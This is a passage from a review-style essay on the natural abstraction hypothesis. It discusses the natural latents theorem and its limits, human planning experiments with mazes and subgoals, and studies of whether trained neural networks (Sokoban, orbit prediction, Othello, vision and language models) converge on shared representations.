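The theorem allows for small errors. If the first variable falls short of mediation by at most ε₁ bits, and either half of the observations leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the second variable, then the first variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the second. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. The two batches usually give the same answer, so seeing the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the answer for the first. The bias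 mediates exactly, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

The majority face is not a natural latent, because it doesn't capture all the information that one batch gives about another. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but someone who knows only that most flips were heads couldn't predict this.

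All of this assumes that a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist. For an exact natural latent, there must be some fact that each of the two parts of the world determines on its own, and the parts must be independent given that fact. Two single flips of the same coin don't meet this requirement. They match two thirds of the time, so they aren't independent, but neither flip determines anything about the other with certainty. So the coin has a good approximate natural latent for an agent that sees long batches of flips, but not for an agent that sees only one flip at a time.

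The theorem also doesn't imply that agents will use natural latents where they exist. It doesn't involve goals. Suppose Bob's only goal is to guess which face will come up more often in the second batch. He only has to remember which face came up more often in the first, which takes one bit. That bit doesn't account for everything the batches have in common, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Alice's estimate can't be recovered from it. Bob will almost always remember the same bit for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time as for one that lands heads 90% of the time.

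Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that many agents will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observations share, so it should suit agents that predict one observation from the other and can carry little information between them. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either observation alone, so it should suit agents that can't rely on any single observation. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on intuition. They apply best to agents that have to predict a broad range of things, unlike Bob, who has only one bet to make.

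### Goals that need the detail

Wentworth's argument doesn't cover goals that concern nearby details. The cat's hairs, for example, matter a great deal to a flea, though not to the mouse. Goals like the flea's may be common, since most living things care a lot about what is right next to them.

Chan and colleagues divide the natural abstraction hypothesis into smaller claims, some of which withstand the objection better than others. One is that most cognitive systems learn *subsets* of the same small stock of abstractions. Agents that deal with a gear may track its speed, mass or temperature, depending on what they want, but none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom. Another is that the stock is roughly discrete, so agents use speed and temperature separately rather than an arbitrary mixture, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. Chan and colleagues also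 describe the claim that general-purpose agents can learn any abstraction in the stock when they need it, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples.

On this version, the plumber and the courier are not a counterexample, because they take different abstractions from the same stock and either could learn the other's trade. This version doesn't imply that they keep the same information, so it is weaker than the sameness claim. It would still preserve much of the hope of understanding a machine with alien goals, since a person could learn any of its concepts she lacked, unless they were too complex for her. But when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023, no selection theorem supported any form of the hypothesis, and no result showed that the stock was discrete. Nayebi has since proved that certain agents converge, but only if they face the same tests.

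An agent's senses may matter as much as its goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that for any abstraction one system forms by observing the world, one could probably build another system with different sensors that doesn't form it. For example, a robot with a black-and-white camera is unlikely to form the concept "blue". Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. But agents with different senses can sometimes form the same concepts. A person can learn that a box is square by looking at it or by feeling its corners, and natural latents are supposed to capture the facts that can be learned in many ways.

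### Settling for a cheaper concept

Agents may fail to learn an abstraction even if it would help nearly all of them. Charlie Steiner (2022) argues in *Take 5* that neural networks and people are too lazy to find all the abstractions that would be useful to them. Training improves a network through small changes. Once the network has found one way to do its task, learning a second way won't raise its score, so training doesn't push it toward one. The way it finds first can depend heavily on its starting point.

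A courier who finds her way by landmarks is lazy in this sense. A street map would help with many other things she might want to do in the city, but she never learns it because it wouldn't speed up today's deliveries. Steiner doesn't think laziness is always bad, since it is usually more efficient than exploring every alternative.

He distinguishes abstractions that are merely useful to many agents from those that certain tasks require. Training will reliably produce the second kind, because a network that lacks them will score poorly. But he suspects that they are very basic, like "discrete object", and don't include anything as specific as "human values".

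Wentworth replied that he means something in between. He now uses "natural abstractions" for those that should be convergent for a "distributed system produced by local selection pressures". Training and evolution are local in this sense because they make small changes and keep the ones that work. This definition leaves out useful abstractions that such a process can't reach, but includes some that an agent could manage without.

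The reply includes the concession that being useful is not enough. It also replaces the question of what information agents with different goals have reason to keep with the question of where different local searches end up. Steiner worried that these searches may end up in different places, and the reply contains no argument that they won't.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, takes this worry further. It compares abstractions to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which are similar because both animals must swim fast without wasting energy. But this shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with very different bodies. Similarly, learners may converge on similar abstractions when their data, tasks and training are similar, and diverge when one of these changes. On this view, natural latents are one important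 source of convergence, but similarities between trained networks don't by themselves show that the shared concepts are features of the world.

One commenter on the post replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. If so, convergence might be less fragile than the comparison with sharks implies. This is plausible for concepts such as solid objects, whose behavior almost any agent in our world has to predict. But the same commenter guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on the human concept of "good".

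### The same information in a different form

Two agents can also disagree about how to divide the world into parts, before they look for what the parts have in common. Chan and colleagues describe two particles on a line that are either both to the left of the midpoint or both to the right. The two positions contain redundant information, because either one reveals which side both particles are on. Describing the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes this redundancy, because the distance doesn't reveal the side. Physicists use both descriptions, and it isn't clear which is right.

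*Natural Latents* improves on the earlier theory by replacing infinite limits with explicit error bounds. But it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, so this problem remains.

Chan and colleagues also point out that information theory does not account for how hard information is to extract. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though no two inputs give the same output. If one agent stores x and another stores such a function of x, their memories contain the same information, yet nobody could work out the first from the second in a reasonable time. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee has the same gap. It shows that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone could find or compute the function. A machine could therefore store the same summary of the world as a person, in a form that the person would not recognise.

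## Experiments with people who plan under limits

The arguments so far are mostly about what limited agents would do if they used their capacity well. People are the easiest embedded agents to test, and psychologists have studied whether people leave out details when they plan, and which ones.

### Seven obstacles in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) asked people to move a blue dot through mazes with the arrow keys. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross of black walls at its centre. The start, the goal and seven blue obstacles changed from maze to maze. People could see the whole maze, so nothing forced them to ignore any of it.

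Ho and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of the maze a construal, and model it as a list of the obstacles she has in mind. She finds the best route that would work if those were the only obstacles, then follows it in the real maze. The value of the construal is

−(number of steps to the goal) − (number of obstacles in the construal).

Suppose the best route takes 14 steps and only two obstacles affect it. Someone who keeps only those two in mind scores −14 − 2 = −16, while keeping all seven in mind gives −14 − 7 = −21. Someone who forgets an obstacle that lies across her route may keep walking into it forever, and then scores about −100, which is finite because later steps count slightly less. An obstacle is therefore worth keeping in mind only if doing so saves more than about one step.

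This is the same trade-off between utility and information as before, where each obstacle in the construal counts as much as one extra step. A good construal is also an abstraction, because it leaves out obstacles but still shows which way to go.

Seven obstacles allow 2^7 = 128 construals. The model assigns higher probabilities to more valuable construals, then adds up the probabilities of the construals that contain a given obstacle. This total predicts how much attention people will give that obstacle.

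### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the model.

These ratings depend on how well people can observe their own thinking, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They gave 78 people mazes whose obstacles disappeared once people started to move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. They then showed people pairs of obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. Some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, like a roadblock on a tempting shortcut. The model predicted both how accurate and how confident people's answers were.

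In two other experiments, the obstacles were hidden, and 346 people had to move the mouse over each one to see it. They were more likely to look at the obstacles that the model weighted more heavily, and looked at those for longer.

Altogether, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 825 people who planned routes. They also tested people who saw the same mazes without planning, and who either watched for a red dot or followed a trail of markers along someone else's route. What these people noticed and remembered did not fully explain the planners' answers, so planning itself seems to have affected what people took in.

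The model fit some measures better than others. A more flexible version, with parameters fitted separately to each measure, explained 87% of the variation between obstacles in how accurately people remembered them, 53% of the variation in awareness in the first experiment, and 30% of the variation in how long people looked at each obstacle in the original mazes.

Ho and colleagues compared a version that omitted this fitting with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search method would run into it. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. On each of nine measures, removing their own predictor caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. They conclude that people balance complexity and usefulness optimally. The results are good evidence that people balance the two, but weaker evidence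 that the balance is optimal.

### Adding obstacles when they get in the way

To find the best construal, the model tries all 128 and checks each resulting plan against the full maze. This takes much more work than planning with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this, and leave open how people find good construals.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, a preprint, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method. The planner starts with none of the blue obstacles in mind, picks a route and imagines following it. Before each step she looks at the next square. If it contains an obstacle, she adds the obstacle to her picture and plans again from there. She may also forget obstacles that she hasn't needed for a while.

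For example, suppose two routes look equally short, but an obstacle blocks one of them. Ho and colleagues' model includes that obstacle because it affects which route is best. A just-in-time planner includes it only if she happens to try the blocked route first.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that their model fitted better. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, its predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what people chose to look at, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. For memory, the two models were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

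They then designed a test for which the models made different predictions. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles, but these didn't affect which bucket it fell into. Others had a large effect, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted, while the older model predicted the opposite. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for the older one.

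People in this test therefore simplified the scene by keeping whatever they came across while imagining the ball's fall, whether or not it mattered to the answer. A different simplification would have served their predictions better.

The just-in-time method also suggests how a small agent could find a useful abstraction without first working through all the detail. But it relies on objects in these tasks affecting only what is close to them, and on the scene staying in view while people plan, so that they can look up a detail when they need it, as Brooks's robots do.

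### When people simplify badly

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of the original maze experiments and tested another 35 people in a laboratory with new mazes. The original model still predicted people's awareness fairly well, but people also tended to notice irrelevant obstacles that were close to relevant ones. The predictions improved when the researchers averaged each obstacle's score with those of its neighbours, as if attention were a spotlight that can't pick out a single object.

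Some people paid attention mainly to the left or right half of a maze even when the relevant obstacles were on both sides. Those who did this in some mazes tended to do it in others.

These departures from the model did little visible harm. In the laboratory, people solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds without long detours, and were faster when their awareness differed more from the model's predictions. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that this may be because other things, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed. Alternatively, the model may misjudge how much effort it takes to represent obstacles. If two neighbouring obstacles are almost as easy to take in as one, including an irrelevant neighbour isn't much of a mistake.

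A simplification can do more harm if people keep it after it has stopped being useful. Psychologists call one form of this functional fixedness, as when someone who needs a hammer doesn't think of using the heavy spanner in her hand. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) proposes that people avoid both the effort of representing details and the effort of switching between representations, and tests this in two preregistered studies. On this account, someone may sensibly keep a poor representation of a problem for a while, because finding a better one takes effort. People who avoid that effort can end up in a similar position to the warehouse robots with the outdated aisle map, although the robots had no choice about their abstractions.

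### Other ways to save effort

These experiments show that people use abstractions, but not that they have to, because a person who kept all seven obstacles in mind could still solve the maze.

People can also save effort by searching less. With two choices at each step, looking three steps ahead means comparing 8 paths, and looking six ahead means comparing 64. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* found that people traded how far they looked ahead against how often they recalculated, as if they could do only a limited number of calculations per step. But looking only three steps ahead also leaves out part of the world, because it ignores everything after the third step.

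### Subgoals and levels of detail

Someone who ignores five of a maze's seven obstacles still sees the other two in full detail. Her picture of the maze is smaller but not necessarily coarser, so the maze experiments support the necessity claim for people more than the levels claim. Research on how people divide up tasks is more relevant to the levels claim.

In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) propose that people spontaneously group the states of an environment into clusters, plan between clusters and then fill in the details, as the courier did with one map of cities and another of streets. They also give a Bayesian model of how people might discover the clusters.

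Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning while still letting them perform well. They tested this theory with 806 people on 30 randomly chosen graphs, which are networks of places and the links between them. The theory fitted people's choices better than two rival accounts of ideal planning did. The best fit came from a simple rule of choosing places with high betweenness centrality, which are those that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. Correa and colleagues' theory explains why this rule works.

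For example, suppose a bridge joins two groups of five houses. Within each group, direct roads connect every house to the others and to the bridge. The bridge is on the shortest route for 25 of the 45 pairs of houses, while no house is on the shortest route between two others. "Get to the bridge" is therefore a useful subgoal for most trips, and someone who adopts it can plan each half of the trip separately.

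This also gives some limited support to the claim that agents with different goals can benefit from the same abstraction. Because of how the roads are laid out, travellers with different destinations can all benefit from treating the bridge as special, although someone who never leaves her own side of it cannot.

In another preprint, *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) let people choose the level of detail. They gave 70 people four tasks involving flasks that differed in temperature, colour and weight. At each step, a participant changed one property of one flask and chose whether to see the effects in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were less reliable. Participants then had to use what they had learned to bring particular flasks to particular values.

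People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. From the first task to the last, medium choices rose from 35% to 46% and coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%. People took about the same time to choose at every level, so medium detail probably wasn't just easier to deal with. Those who used medium detail more achieved slightly more goals (a correlation of 0.24), although this doesn't show that using it caused their success.

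The result suggests that people can learn how much detail a task needs. It is weaker evidence that they need several levels of detail, because a person who switched between levels may just have been looking for the best one.

### A temporary picture and a lasting stock of concepts

People's memory of a maze depended partly on whether they had planned a route through it or watched it for a red dot. Even people with the same task differed in what they noticed. These findings are evidence against the strong claim that agents in the same surroundings would represent the same things whatever they were trying to do.

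It doesn't count against the weaker claim that agents draw different abstractions from the same stock, as long as we separate two things that an agent has:

- a temporary simplification, which contains the details it uses for its current task;
- a lasting stock of concepts, from which it can build simplifications for many tasks.

Someone planning a route through a maze may ignore an obstacle in the top corner but still keep the concept of an obstacle. If the goal moves to that corner, she can quickly take the obstacle into account. Dai and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's model of its current task from a library of reusable elements that it keeps for later tasks.

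The experiments are mostly evidence about temporary simplifications. Ho and colleagues' model starts with a list of obstacles and predicts which ones a person will use, but it doesn't explain how the person came to divide the maze into obstacles. Dai and colleagues gave participants a fixed choice of flask properties and levels of detail. The participants in all these studies were people who already shared many concepts.

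To test whether agents with different goals form the same lasting concepts, researchers could put people in an unfamiliar world, give them different goals for long enough that they had to form new concepts, and then compare those concepts. Even if the concepts matched, this might be because people have similar brains and senses, so the result might not extend to other kinds of agent.

### Planners with different limits

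People's simplifications depend on human limits, such as a small working memory and attention that spreads to neighbouring objects. An AI system may easily store seven obstacles, or even seven thousand, but may have other limits. We therefore can't infer from these experiments which details it would leave out.

Chen and colleagues simulated several planning methods on 40 random mazes, varying the penalties for computation and for keeping objects in mind. The just-in-time method did best under most combinations of penalties. But when the penalty for computation was high and the penalty for memory was low, it was best to include every obstacle from the start, probably because a just-in-time planner has to plan again whenever it comes across a new obstacle.

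The amount of data also affects whether a learner chooses coarse or fine readings. Dai and colleagues simulated a learner in a version of the flask task where coarse readings were the most reliable. When it could make 1,000 changes to the flasks per task, it chose fine readings 91% of the time, because it could average out their errors. When it could make only 20, it chose coarse readings 59% of the time.

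## Experiments with trained AI systems

A neural network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. Any abstractions the trained network uses that its designers didn't build in must have come from training. Researchers can look for these abstractions inside the network, which is much harder to do with a person, but they usually have to guess in advance what they might find.

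### Arrows in a puzzle game

In the game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error. Its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions, but they gave it a memory laid out in an 8-by-8 grid, like the board, and three rounds of calculation before each move.

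Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned ahead, it would keep track, for each square, of the direction, if any, from which the player will next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which she will next push a box off it. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from weighted sums of a network's internal activity. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the memory held information about future moves that was hard to read from the board.

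Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network seemed to drop some when they turned out to be blocked. Making the network stand still for five steps at the start gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, during which the arrows came to predict its later actions more accurately.

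A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's memory. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow pointing along the long one. Depending on which layer of the network they altered, the player took the long route 90–99% of the time, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. They redirected a box 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% with random patterns.

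This is good evidence that the network uses an abstraction. An arrow shows which way a box will go next, but not when, or what the player will do in the meantime. Like the agents that had to remember whether "up" worked normally, the network kept what its task required. But its grid-shaped memory made it easy to store one fact per square, so its designers partly determined the level of detail. Both kinds of arrow describe single squares, so the experiment doesn't show planning at more than one level. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different type of network and from a version of *Pac-Man*, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

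### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law can also be used to answer many other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict planetary orbits had also learned Newton's law.

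The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in simulated solar systems. The training data covered 10 million systems, each a list of 1,000 observations. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples, but when they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where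 m₁ is one of the masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The test may be a little unfair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so it may be hard for any network to work out the force from the path. This can't explain the whole failure, because a network that had learned the law but not the mass should still have got the effect of distance right, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

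### What the networks learned instead

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier used probes to look for representations of the board inside networks trained on lists of moves. Their results depended on how they described the board, such as whether the description changed with whose turn it was.

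Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on such choices, so they looked at how networks learn a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on some of the labels, and checked how it labelled other games. If the network generalizes based on the board position, it should give the same label to two games that have reached the same position and be able to give different labels to games that haven't.

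On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. The same type of network with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training made some other types of network much better at treating identical positions alike, but usually worse at telling different ones apart. All the trained networks played legally about 90% of the time.

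The trained networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues taught a network to draw the board, its drawing often had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. A simpler example is a counter that can move left, move right or stay put on a row of five squares. The three middle squares all allow the same moves, so a learner that groups positions by legal moves will treat them as one, even though they are different distances from the left end.

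Such a grouping is an abstraction for the query "which moves are legal now?", which is close to the one the networks were trained to answer. So these experiments show that training can produce abstractions that suit the training task but do badly on others. The networks that scored better on the labelling test also tended to be better at learning new tasks about the board, such as working out which colour had more discs. This is evidence that an accurate abstraction is useful for many tasks, but not that a system trained on one task will acquire it.

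### A shorter memory and a different law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network hadn't found gravity. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the input didn't show that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. The network learned this order only partly during training. The best linear reading of its codes for the intervals explained about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. With positions this distorted, the network could hardly have calculated distances, let alone forces.

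Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see, and used probes to look for either the force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions visible | Variation in force explained | Variation in ellipse explained |
|---|---|---|
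| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

We can see why from the approximate rule for finding a planet's next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue around it.

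The networks that used ellipses predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Kepler's description was therefore the better abstraction for their training task. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian networks would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they don't test this. Their probes show that the force is present in the network, but not that the network would rely on it when learning a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues' simulated planets all orbited the same sun, so the networks didn't have to handle different masses.

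### Do limits cause abstraction?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the limit on memory changed which abstraction the network formed, but not whether it formed one. The necessity claim might lead us to expect more abstraction from a network with a tighter limit, though even a network that can see 100 positions leaves out a great deal when it summarises them as an ellipse.

They also varied the level of detail, using a simpler task of predicting points on a wave. Let R² be the share of the variation in true position that a probe could recover from the network's codes. With D training examples and V intervals, they found that

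1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the network's map equally accurate. But too few intervals make the predictions coarse. For orbits, the best number was in between, and it increased with the amount of data. Similarly, in the mathematics of limited agents, finer maps were better only for agents with enough experience.

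Once each interval's code contained about eight numbers, adding more hardly improved the map. In these small networks, limited data seems to have affected the abstraction more than limited code size.

None of these experiments varied the number of tasks. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) cites a proof by Vafidis and colleagues that agents which perfectly solve many evidence-weighing tasks must form "disentangled" representations, which keep separate facts separate. The proof is about perfect agents and isn't evidence about trained ones. Berke and colleagues' simulations did vary the number of tasks, but their agents evolved and saw only two colours, so we can't assume that training a large network would have the same effect.

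### Comparing pictures with captions

Most of the evidence on whether different networks form the same abstractions comes from a debate that began in 2024. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. They claimed that as vision and language networks get larger, the two kinds become more alike in which things they represent as similar. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that neural networks largely converge on common representations.

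Huh and colleagues compared vision and language networks using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language network does the same for each caption. For each picture and its caption, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours according to each network and counted how many the two networks shared. The score is the average fraction shared, so it would be 1 if the neighbours always matched and about 0.01 by chance for unrelated networks. Better language models had higher scores.

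Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that other common measures of similarity favour large networks even when there is no real similarity. There are two reasons:

- Some measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, which rises as the networks use more numbers to describe each item.
- Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers give them 288 chances to find a high score.

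To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling normally produces. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure that compares all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. Networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

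Shuffling corrects for chance agreement, but doesn't show what the remaining agreement is based on. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in both networks may be the only other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision network might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language network it might be a caption about the same model of car.

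When Koepke and colleagues compared one vision network with one language network, their similarity score was 0.135 on the original collection but only 0.008 on a collection of 15 million. Pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data stayed about as similar on the larger collection. The score for pictures and captions also stayed stable when it was based on the nearest 1% of the collection rather than a fixed number of neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Richer captions or stronger language models didn't close the gap, and the upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported levelled off for recent models.

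A rough calculation suggests how coarse the shared structure is. Suppose two networks sort the items into the same equal-sized categories but choose neighbours within each category at random. With 1,024 items, 14 categories would give a score of about 0.14. With 15 million items, 14 categories would give a score of almost zero, and a score of 0.008 would require about 12,000. So the networks seem to share much more than a few broad categories, but to differ on most of what distinguishes the thousand or so items within each of the 12,000.

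*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that survive Gröger and colleagues' correction differ from the others both in what they compare and in whether they use near neighbours or the whole collection. It is therefore hard to tell which difference explains the result.

The pattern is a little like that of the second drinks machine, but the details on which agents differed there hardly mattered. Scores based on neighbours don't measure how much the details affect what a network does, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that stronger evidence may have to come from how networks use their representations in tasks.

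### Translating without a dictionary

Two networks can hold the same information even if they place different items close together. A stronger test is whether one network's representations can be translated into the other's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) gives a method for translating between text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers. The method uses no examples of the same passage encoded by both networks. It learns to convert each network's lists into a common form, and then into the form the other network uses.

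The translated list was closest to the correct passage's list 99% of the time in one test and 95% in another. Without translation, the first network's lists were almost never closest to the correct one, and the correct passage ranked about 4,000th on average. One worry about natural latents is that two agents might store the same information in forms that nobody could convert into each other. These results ease that worry, at least for these encoders, because a computer could find the conversion.

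But all the encoders handled text. Koepke and colleagues also found that networks given the same kind of data remain similar, so this success doesn't conflict with their results for pictures and captions. The success doesn't imply that we could translate the concepts of a machine that learned from something other than human writing.

### The same textbook

When two trained networks classify things in the same way, the reason may be the things themselves or similarities in the networks' training data. Studies usually have difficulty telling which. The networks learn from large collections of text and pictures that often overlap, and even when they don't, people produced nearly all of the material. People chose what to photograph, put the interesting object in the middle and wrote the captions, so a network could learn human categories without being explicitly taught them.

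Language models are an extreme case. Gurnee and Tegmark, cited by Liu and colleagues, found something like a map of the world inside a language model. Zhu gives a reason to expect more of this: text describes many actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to predict text also learns something about how the world works. But the people who wrote the text had already decided what was worth describing.

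Shared data matters a great deal for the claim that agents with different goals will form the same abstractions on their own. It matters less if we only want to understand networks trained on human data, which may have familiar concepts whatever the reason.

Rusnak thinks comparisons with the brain count against this explanation, because some studies find that networks and human brains also represent things similarly. But he also stresses that people put their own representations into the images and words they create. If networks learn from those, the same explanation may account for their similarity to brains. In his own experiment, several vision networks agreed more with a reference network about beautiful photographs than about ugly ones. He takes this to suggest that beauty has an objective basis. The networks might also agree more because beautiful photographs are clearer, or more like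 the pictures people choose to put online.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes a one-to-one match between events in the world and what each sensor records, so no information is lost whichever sensor a network uses. But real photographs leave out whatever is behind the camera, and captions leave out most of what is in the photograph. The argument therefore excludes the loss of information that makes abstraction necessary for a small agent.

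### Similar networks find similar answers

Networks may also agree because people designed them in similar ways. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope-manipulation task. Each network had a fixed vision component, already trained by other researchers, and a new component that learned to predict. The predicting components all had the same design, but the vision components differed. Most were transformers, and one was a ResNet, an older design that processes images differently.

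During ten rounds of training, the predictors attached to transformers generally became more alike. Similar vision components alone don't explain this, because in most cases the predictors were less alike than their vision components after the first round. The predictor attached to the ResNet stayed the least similar to the others.

The ResNet version was also worse at most tasks. It succeeded at one pushing task 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the best version. So it may have differed from the reference network because it hadn't learned enough. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three transformer versions that were among the most similar to the reference network. This suggests that design had a separate effect.

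Li and colleagues also joined early layers of one predictor to later layers of another, with a small trained adapter in between. Several of these combinations still planned well, which shows that one network could use information from another. But the adapter may have contributed to this result, and Koepke and colleagues cite research on networks that are functionally compatible even though their internal representations are not aligned.

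Within each environment, Li and colleagues' networks all had the same data and task. Giving subjects different goals in an unfamiliar world would test people's lasting concepts, but the experiment would work better with AI agents. Researchers could give the agents different designs, let each collect its own data, and keep human text and pictures out of their world. Researchers would also need to compare these agents with others of the same designs in a different world, to tell whether any similarity came from the world or from the agents.

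### Selected or sought?

Learned abstractions are evidence that training selects for abstraction. Training produced the Sokoban network's arrows, just as it would produce a bird classifier's descriptions of beaks and wings, and neither network would need to have abstraction as a goal.

None of these experiments shows a system working to improve its own abstractions as a means to another goal. The Sokoban network improved its plan when researchers forced it to spend more time calculating, but it used the same concepts throughout. Lewandowski and colleagues rewarded their agents for continuing to adapt, so the agents had a reason to keep learning, but learning was the goal rather than a means to another. The people who chose between coarse and fine readings of flasks came closer, but researchers had prepared the choices for them.

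A better test would let the system choose whether to spend time improving its abstraction. Suppose an AI courier arrives in an unfamiliar city and earns a reward only for deliveries. It can spend 50 minutes surveying the streets, which will then save it one minute per delivery. With 200 deliveries to make, it should do the survey, and with 20 it shouldn't. If it chooses correctly in both cases, and in new cities with different kinds of goods to deliver, that would be evidence that it improves its map because the map is useful. It would then be pursuing a better abstraction as a means to its goals, even if it had learned to do this through training.

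Comparing long and short jobs can help show whether an AI agent is improving its own abstractions or just has a habit of writing outlines. An agent might outline a large computer program before changing it for either reason. If it writes the same outline when it only has to correct one spelling mistake, it may just be doing so out of habit.
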